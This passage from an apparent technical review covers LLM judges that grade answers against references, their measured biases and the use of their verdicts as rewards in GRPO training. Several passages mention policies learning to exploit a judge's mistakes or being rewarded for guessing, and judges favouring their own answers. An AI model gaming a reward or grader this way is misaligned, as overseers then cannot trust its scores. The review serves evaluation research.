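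Comparing a judge with human labels may not reveal such errors. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to grade as if the reference were correct and to report any errors separately. This was reasonable because they had already checked the references. But an annotator following that rule with the uncorrected triangle reference would also have marked "3" as incorrect, agreeing with the judge on a wrong label. To find wrong references, people have to look up or work out the answers themselves.

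Small errors remain even after careful checking. One of the analysts' questions gives a property value of $550,750,000, but the calculation in the reference answer uses $550,744,249. Both values give a final answer of 34.5%.

### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge can also disregard the reference. Krumdick and colleagues told judges in the prompt that the reference is always correct. One of their deliberately wrong references confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts, which are American savings accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and marked an accurate response correct. They saw GPT-4o do this several times but never saw another judge do it. When judges accepted responses that contradicted a wrong reference, the cause was usually faulty reasoning.

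GPT-4o's label was right in that case, but a judge that overrides the reference with its own answer will give a wrong label when that answer is mistaken. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 judges failed to follow a reference that conflicted with their own answer. They replaced the references in four sets of questions and wrote a one-sentence answer to match each original and each replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference in the prompt, even if the answer is false.

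Some of the replacements were random answers of the same type. For Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, "Bing Russell" replaced "Shere Khan". When GPT-4o had to grade the answer "Bing Russell", it wrote that the reference was incorrect and rejected the answer. Other replacements were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the replacement. Since half of the answers matched the reference, guessing would give 50%:

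| Judge | Random replacements | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to reason | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Most judges' scores dropped the most on SciQ. On PopQA, which has many "who" questions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 98.0% to 70.9% with random replacements.

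The judges failed in different ways. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the new reference and about the same share of the true answers that contradicted it. Qwen2.5-72B, which provided the reward in the study by Yang and colleagues, accepted 77% of the true answers that contradicted the new reference.

With the original references, Qwen2.5-72B also wrongly accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers on SciQ and 16% on Natural Questions. These errors may matter more than the reaction to absurd references, because a policy's wrong answers are usually plausible. However, some of the SciQ answers labeled wrong were arguably not wrong. One question asks what series of things makes up Iceland, and the reference is "volcanoes" while the supposedly wrong answer is "glaciers".

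Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable. Their data support this for model size, since larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones of the same family. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason did far better than the ordinary one, so the newest judges may have largely overcome the problem.

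Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o less. With random replacements on SciQ, an explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced its drop from 49 to 34 points, and adding worked examples made no difference. Asking it to reason first increased that drop to 66 points, but reduced the drop with plausible replacements from 22 to 18. Lee, Hwang and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

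These experiments probably overstate how often judges overrule references in ordinary grading. The replacement references were false and often absurd. One named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and a judge that rejects this makes a mistake only because of its instructions. Real conflicts between a judge and a reference are more informative, and they are common. GPT-5's own answer differed from the original reference on 351 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions.

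For such questions, Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, and accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference matches their beliefs. But the judges had graded about as well with the original reference, which contradicted their own answer. The judges were probably unsure of that answer and so accepted a different one. If so, judges mainly overrule references that they confidently believe to be false. Such beliefs will often be right, but they can also be popular misconceptions or out of date.

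### Answers that change, and questions with many answers

References are especially useful for recent facts, which a judge may not have learned in training. Judges also seem fairly likely to follow the reference on such facts. FreshQA, one of the four question sets, classifies questions by how quickly their answers change. Replacing the reference reduced accuracy least for questions with fast-changing answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about these facts.

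But references also go out of date, and a judge that follows an old one will reject an up-to-date answer. The reference for "Who captains Argentina?" needs to change whenever the captain does. Researchers can either update their references or put a date in the question, as in "Who captained Argentina at the 2022 World Cup?", so that the answer stays the same.

If a question has several right answers, the reference has to list all of them or the judge has to recognize the missing ones. Suppose the question is "Name a novel by Charles Dickens" and the only reference is *Bleak House*. A judge that only compares texts will reject the correct answer *Hard Times* along with the incorrect answer *Middlemarch*. To accept *Hard Times*, the judge needs the fact that Dickens wrote it, which the reference doesn't supply, so it has to assess this answer as a reference-free judge would.

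No list of acceptable answers to an open-ended request can be complete, but a reference can still serve as an example of a good answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges and five sets of paired responses for which people had marked the better one. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The judges picked the better response about two percentage points more often with two existing prompts that simply included a reference than with the corresponding prompts without one. Shi and colleagues instead told the judges to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matched it. With this prompt, the judges chose correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% with the team's own prompt without a reference.

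Weaker judges generally gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 86% and Qwen2.5 14B fell by one point. This is consistent with the reference mainly supplying knowledge that the stronger judges already have.

The results are only indirect evidence about correctness labels, because they concern which of two responses people preferred, and some of the data measure instruction following or summary quality. The prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which could count against a correct answer that differs from it. When Shi and colleagues used such judges in training, references improved the models' overall scores, but for one of the two models the benefit was smaller on creative tasks.

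## Systematic errors in judges' verdicts

Judges also make mistakes when the reference is right, and some of these mistakes are systematic. Research on them goes back largely to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they found that judges can show position bias, favoring an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) credits the same paper with the term "self-enhancement bias", for a judge's preference for its own answers. Much of the later work also asks judges which of two answers is better, so its results may not apply to a judge that labels a single answer correct or incorrect.

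### Position, length and presentation

Soumik (2026), in a paper that happens to share the title *Judging the Judges* with the 2024 study described earlier, gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer with a certain feature, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that the judge always chose the answer with that feature:

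| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The position of an answer had almost no effect on verdicts. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04. This test is easy because a judge can detect that the texts are the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence, from 25 judges and pairs of different texts shown in both orders. A judge without position bias should choose the first text about half the time. The median judge did so 52% of the time in one task and 50% in another.

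A judge that grades a single answer may be given a list of acceptable reference answers. In the 2024 paper *Judging the Judges*, judges were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early in the list. Shuffling the list hardly affected the larger judges, but most of the smaller ones changed some of their verdicts.

Soumik tested the effect of length with answers that a model had expanded to almost three times their original length without adding facts. Three judges clearly preferred the longer versions. Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred the shorter ones, but this could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. All five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off version 88–100% of the time, so they could still tell padding from substance to some extent.

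In single-answer grading, there is less evidence that length makes judges lenient. The GPT-3.5 judges described earlier were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict on long answers, and Santilli and colleagues found no clear length bias in a larger judge.

The preference for Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) was the largest or nearly the largest bias in four of the five judges. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. But the two versions had the same content, so there was little except formatting to decide between them. Formatting probably matters much less when a judge compares one answer with a reference, because the judge then has a better basis for its verdict.

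There is less evidence on whether a confident tone sways judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases of judges, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable". If the effect is real, it should be strongest in judges that are not given a reference answer.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

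Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They then compared how often a judge wrongly accepted its own failures and those of other companies' models:

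$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{FPR on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average FPR on answers from unrelated models}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with every model. On the code tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. On written instructions, it ranged from about 1.0 to 1.5 across all twelve judges, and for most the difference from 1 was within the margin of error.

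The ratio of 20 makes GPT-5's errors seem more common than they were. It gave the right verdict on 97% of the code tests, and a judge that rarely accepts other models' failures will have a large ratio even if it accepts only a modest share of its own. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the answers by difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was 0 in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the other three.

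This need not be favoritism, since a model that misunderstands a programming task may write a faulty program and later approve it as the judge because of the same misunderstanding. Reference-free judges have the same problem with facts, as described earlier. However, Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open judges which answers they had written. On the code tests, the ratio was 1.88 for the answers the judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. This difference is harder to explain by shared misunderstandings alone.

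Giving the judge a reference answer should remove much of its self-preference, but may not remove all of it. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had several models grade answers to questions that require more than one step of research, with references. On one of the two question sets, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. This is direct evidence of self-preference in factual grading, though it comes from only a few judges and one set of questions.

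Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they graded them singly. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. These differences may not all be bias, since the other judges may also be wrong and a model's own answer may deserve a high rating. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three models as "gold judges" to separate quality from bias, and finds that writing style and the data used in a judge's later training influence self-preference.

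Self-preference also seems weaker for facts than for communication. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the bias across judges was stronger on communication criteria than on accuracy criteria. GPT-5 gave itself about four points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain.

### Incomplete and meaningless answers

For factual grading, a more important weakness is that judges accept incomplete answers. In the 2024 *Judging the Judges*, people classified the errors in 900 answers that a small Llama 2 model had given to TriviaQA questions. The table shows how often two judges rejected each kind of wrong answer:

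| Error in the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong person, place or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Is under-specified | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Names too few items | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Names too many items | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The last three kinds each made up less than 3% of the errors, so their rates are very uncertain. The difference between the first two is much more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo almost never accepted the wrong name but accepted about two-thirds of the answers that were too vague. A judge with this weakness will overrate a model that gives the year when the question asks for the full date.

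The paper also estimates each judge's leniency. It assumes that the judge applies the grading rules correctly with probability *P*<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>, whatever the answer says. The two error rates then follow:

$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-P_c)P_+$$

*P*<sub>c</sub> equals Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (FPR). The leniency *P*<sub>+</sub> is FPR/(1 − J), which is above one half whenever the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than it rejects of right ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, *P*<sub>c</sub> was 0.85 and *P*<sub>+</sub> was 0.66, so it accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 5% of right ones. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were about 13% and 3%.

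*Judging the Judges* concludes that judges tend to answer "correct" when in doubt. Its estimates don't prove this, because they only express the error rates in another form. A judge that confidently accepted vague answers as correct would produce the same estimates.

Some judges also failed much simpler tests. In three of these tests, every answer was "Yes", "Sure" or a repetition of the question. Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of these answers, although it agreed fairly well with people on real ones. The judge may have graded a reference answer instead, because these answers contained nothing to grade. In a fourth test, every answer was an exact copy of a reference answer, and many judges still rejected some.

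These failures occurred in models from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges may not share them. The tests are still worth running because they cost almost nothing and need no human labels. The problem can be absent from ordinary agreement figures, since few models reply "Sure" to a quiz question unless training has rewarded them for it.

### Different verdicts on the same answer

A judge can also be unreliable without favoring anything. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked judges whether 250 statements from TruthfulQA were true, without giving them references. They asked about each statement in two wordings, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and repeated each prompt unchanged. The table shows how often some of the judges gave the same verdict both times:

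| Judge | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% |

Rewording the prompt changed about six more verdicts per hundred than repeating it did, averaged over 24 judges. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that made the same mistake both times would score 100%. Ratings were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, rewording changed 18 more ratings per hundred than repetition did. The difference fell to seven per hundred when 4 and 5 counted as "high" and the rest as "low".

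Nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose the most probable word each time. DeepSeek V4 Flash still changed 9% of its verdicts on identical prompts. Consistency also depended on the software used to call the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated all its verdicts when the researchers called it directly, but only 91% when an agent program sent it the statements in batches of fifty.

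Verdicts can also change when the judge model is updated. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *SLMJury* that the versions of commercial models can change without notice. A newer version may be more or less consistent than an older one. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict after rewording more often than an older Gemini Flash (97.6% against 89.6%), but Llama 4 Scout did so less often than the older Llama 3.3 70B (89.2% against 95.2%). These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update.

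### When errors change a ranking

Errors that affect all models alike may not change their ranking. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 62%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A then scores 61.0% and B 62.7%, so both scores are slightly too high but the order is right. If A's writing style leads the judge to accept 20% of its wrong answers, however, A scores 65.0% and ranks above B.

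The scores in the 2024 *Judging the Judges* show that this happens with real judges. The table gives the scores of two models on the same 400 questions:

| Graded by | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0% | 68.5% |

Both judges put the two models in the wrong order, but for different reasons. GPT-4 Turbo underrated only Mistral Instruct, by eight points, and scored the other eight models within about two points of the human result. Llama 3 70B overrated all nine models, mostly by two to six points, but it overrated Llama 2 13B Chat by twelve. Subtracting a judge's average leniency from all its scores would therefore not have corrected either ranking. To detect such errors, researchers need human labels for each model they compare.

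### Swapped orders, reasoning and stricter instructions

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. Soumik tested this, and also tested asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, while LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with one that is only superficially attractive. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the judges' agreement with the human labels:

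| Judge | Swapping, MT-Bench | Swapping, LLMBar | Reasoning, MT-Bench | Reasoning, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.3 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |

Swapping lowered agreement on LLMBar because one answer in each pair is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Most of the small gains could be due to chance, since the MT-Bench sample was too small to reliably detect differences of less than four or five points. Reasoning clearly helped Claude, and it also reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large.

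Laddha and colleagues tested 13 small judges on single answers with a reference, asking for a one-word verdict in one condition and allowing long reasoning in the other. A program supplied the correct labels by comparing final answers. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 77.5% to 86.6%, but lowered that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 89.6% to 87.2%. Eight of the 13 judges did better without reasoning on mathematics, where they often only had to match a number. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

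Reasoning does not seem to remove self-preference. On the written instructions that Pombal and colleagues tested, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was about the same at low and high reasoning effort. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6.

More detailed or stricter instructions have had mixed results. In the 2024 *Judging the Judges*, detailed guidelines slightly improved the agreement of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B with people, but most weaker judges did worse with them. Laddha and colleagues told their best judges to be strict or lenient, among other roles, and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. Stable accuracy may hide a real change, because a stricter judge could make fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only separate error rates would show whether strictness helps with vague answers.

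On answers to Natural Questions, Verga and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.52 between GPT-4 and human graders with no examples in the prompt, and 0.63 with examples. Kappa rose to 0.73 when they also told GPT-4 not to "overthink" and not to worry about whether an answer was true beyond what the reference said. The same instruction severely harmed GPT-3.5's performance as a judge, so a prompt that works for one judge needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

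### Juries of several models

Verga and colleagues formed a jury of three smaller models from different companies, which decided by majority vote. They compared its verdicts with human labels on three sets of questions with references. The table shows Cohen's kappa:

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
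| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The jury had a higher kappa than GPT-4 on all three question sets, at less than a seventh of the price. But GPT-4 performed unusually badly here, since a better prompt alone raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.73. Compared with its own best member, the jury's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher on two sets and 0.006 lower on the third. The jury's main advantage was that its scoring errors varied less between the models being judged. On the multi-step questions, these errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

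Juries also reduce self-preference. With a jury of five judges from different companies, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some bias remained, partly because the judges wrongly accepted many of the same failures.

Such shared errors limit what voting can achieve. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the jury is worth roughly this many independent judges:

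$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' combined verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. The correlation among the judges was 0.39, so the nine together were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, the combined verdict would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

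On two other datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges' errors could be less correlated on short factual answers with a clear reference, but a jury also has fewer errors to correct there. Laddha and colleagues' best small judges were already about 89% accurate, and combining their votes added only 0.06 points. Letting the judges debate before voting lowered accuracy in every version the team tried.

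Better judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed jury of eleven judges, including five weaker open models, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges by the same formula but was right only 91.5% of the time, because the weaker judges' extra mistakes outweighed their independence. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong judges had a smaller advantage, the mixed jury was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three strong judges.

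*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that juries that take the median of several judges' scores did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers. But researchers need human labels to identify the best judge, and a jury can protect them from relying on a bad one.

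## How the labels become a training reward

When a judge grades a benchmark, each error changes the score by the same amount. In GRPO training, the effect of a verdict depends on the judge's verdicts on the other answers to the same question, because GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above the average for that question.

### One training step

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to "Who captained Argentina at the 2022 World Cup?". The judge compares each answer with the reference, and the program records a reward *r* of 1 or 0. It then calculates each answer's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

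$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If the judge accepts one answer, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or +2.65, and the others get −0.38. The table shows how this changes with the number of accepted answers:

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
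| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The program then adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over all tokens of an answer and all answers in the group. This is the version that Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, use:

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

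Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If the advantage is positive, making the token more probable increases the quantity, but only until the token is a fraction ε more probable than before (20% for ε = 0.2). The last term penalizes moving too far from a fixed earlier copy of the policy. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer reasons well but ends with the wrong name, the good reasoning becomes less probable too.

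A single false acceptance has a large effect when the question is hard. If all eight answers are wrong, a perfect judge rejects them all and the policy learns nothing from the group. But if the judge mistakenly accepts "Ángel Di María", that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

When all rewards are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) normalize over a whole batch of answers and set the result to zero if all the rewards are equal, because the questions are then too hard or too easy for the policy. Equal rewards are common with binary labels. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, a group of eight contains no right answer 66% of the time. To get fewer groups with equal rewards, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question eight times before training,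 then dropped the questions it always or never got right.

The normalization also means that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore train the policy exactly as 1 and 0 do. To penalize wrong answers more than refusals, researchers need at least three different values.

### Binary labels and soft rewards

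A soft reward replaces the label with the judge's probability of "correct", calculated from the two verdict tokens as described earlier. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the probability of "Yes" to score solutions. Su, Yu and colleagues used such scores to train a policy in a later version of their paper (2026).

Most of their soft rewards were close to binary. Of 3,000 rewards for mathematics answers, only 266 (9%) were between 0.1 and 0.9. But small differences can matter after normalization. If seven answers get 0.01 and one gets 0.03, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the judge had fully accepted one answer and rejected the other seven. Soft rewards therefore provide a training signal even when a binary judge would have rejected every answer, but that signal may be noise.

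A cut-off can limit this problem. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} \sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u) \ge a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{\log p_{\text{Yes}} - \log p_{\text{No}}}{\tau}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns *u* into a number between 0 and 1. Scores below *a* become 0, so a group of clearly wrong answers produces no update. The temperature τ controls how sharply the reward separates confident verdicts from doubtful ones.

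### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because the usual scoring gives a refusal no more points than a wrong answer, so guessing can only help, as it does for students in exams. They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Wei and colleagues suggested the same penalty rule for SimpleQA, but without telling the model the penalty.

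In GRPO with binary rewards, "I don't know" can never have a positive advantage. Its advantage is negative if the judge accepts any other answer in the group and zero if it accepts none.

*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The table applies both schemes to two groups of eight answers:

| Group | Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
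|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 refusals, 4 wrong | binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | three values | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 6 correct, 1 refusal, 1 wrong | binary | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| | three values | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

With three reward values, the program reinforces refusals if the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, and discourages them if the group contains fewer. The policy can therefore learn to refuse only the questions it usually gets wrong. *TruthRL* reports that hallucinations fell by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yue and Vance's scheme, which gives half a point for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer, produces the same advantages after this normalization.

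The policy can learn to refuse only if it sometimes does so already, because training reinforces only answers the policy has written. It may also learn to refuse too early. If it currently gets a question right one time in four, the reward favors refusal, even though it might have learned to answer correctly with more training.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A policy can also state how confident it is, and the reward can depend on both the label and that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If *c* is the correctness label and *q* the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

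$$R = c - (c - q)^2$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and one with 50% confidence earns 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so stating the true probability *p* as the confidence maximizes it. The average reward is then *p*², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to choose a worse answer just because its chance of being right is easier to estimate. Damani and colleagues report better-calibrated confidence without a loss of accuracy.

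*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score. A correct answer given with confidence *q* receives log *q*, and a wrong one receives log(1 − *q*). This also gives the model the highest expected reward when it reports its true confidence. But the score alone doesn't favor correct answers, since a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores the same as a correct one with 100%. RLCR avoids this problem by adding *c*, which rewards correctness directly.

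If a judge supplies the labels for such a reward, the policy learns to predict the probability that the judge will accept its answer. That probability matches the chance that the answer is correct only if the judge is accurate.

### Training gains across many subjects

Su and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions in their exam data had single-term numerical answers that a rule could check. They used ExamQA for the multi-subject tests. It is a Chinese collection of college-level questions on medicine, law, economics, chemistry and over 40 other subjects. They removed the multiple-choice options and translated the questions into English.

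In the 2026 version, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions. The judge saw only the last line of each response, along with the question and reference. They compared exact matching with two judges, the large Qwen2.5-72B and a judge of 7 billion parameters that they had trained on 160,000 of the large judge's verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 other ExamQA questions for three training methods. REINFORCE and RLOO are alternatives to GRPO:

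| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Large judge, binary | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| Large judge, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Small trained judge, binary | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Small trained judge, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The untrained policy scored 15.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers raised this to 23.1%. Rewards from both judges beat exact matching under all three methods, and soft rewards scored 1.5 to 5.3 points higher than binary ones. In mathematics, the judges beat exact matching by about three to six points, but soft rewards gave no clear gain.

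More training data made the difference much larger. With 20,000 questions, the policy trained with the small judge scored 30.8%, compared with 26.2% for the policy trained with exact matching. With 100,000 questions, the scores were 35.0% and 16.9%, as the policy trained with exact matching had become steadily worse.

Qwen2.5-72B graded all these test answers. It had also provided the reward or trained the judge that did, so these scores have the same weakness as those of Yang and colleagues. On 500 answers, it agreed with people 93% of the time (a kappa of 0.83), which is good, but the policy could still have learned to exploit Qwen2.5-72B's mistakes.

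The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On three general benchmarks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the policy trained with RLOO and the small judge averaged 34.0%, compared with 31.7% for exact matching and 26.8% before training. On five mathematics benchmarks, it scored 50.6% against 49.6%. The judge probably made the policy more capable, but by less than the ExamQA scores alone suggest.

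The choice of policy also mattered. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on mathematics, exact matching led to a score of 49.3%, while the small judge's binary reward led to only 23.1%. The large judge did as well as exact matching. Su and colleagues had trained the small judge on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, so it may have been unreliable on another model's answers.

Soft rewards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without special training, worked poorly with some methods. The policy scored 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO, both worse than before training, but 27.1% under GRPO. Su and colleagues explain that small models often assign low probabilities to correct answers even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. GRPO may work better because its normalization corrects for scores that are uniformly too low.

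### Other training results

Ma and colleagues trained a smaller judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, on labels from Gemini 2.0. It generates brief reasoning before its verdict. In one example, it accepted "4.9 N·m" where the reference answer was "4.9 J", a match that a rule had rejected. They used the judge to train models on about 230,000 web questions in physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. A response with no recognizable final answer gets a reward of −0.5. An accepted answer gets 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from that of the reference answer.

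The table compares their model of 4 billion parameters with the model they started from and with Alibaba's own chat version of it:

| Benchmark | Before training | Alibaba's version | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 61.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
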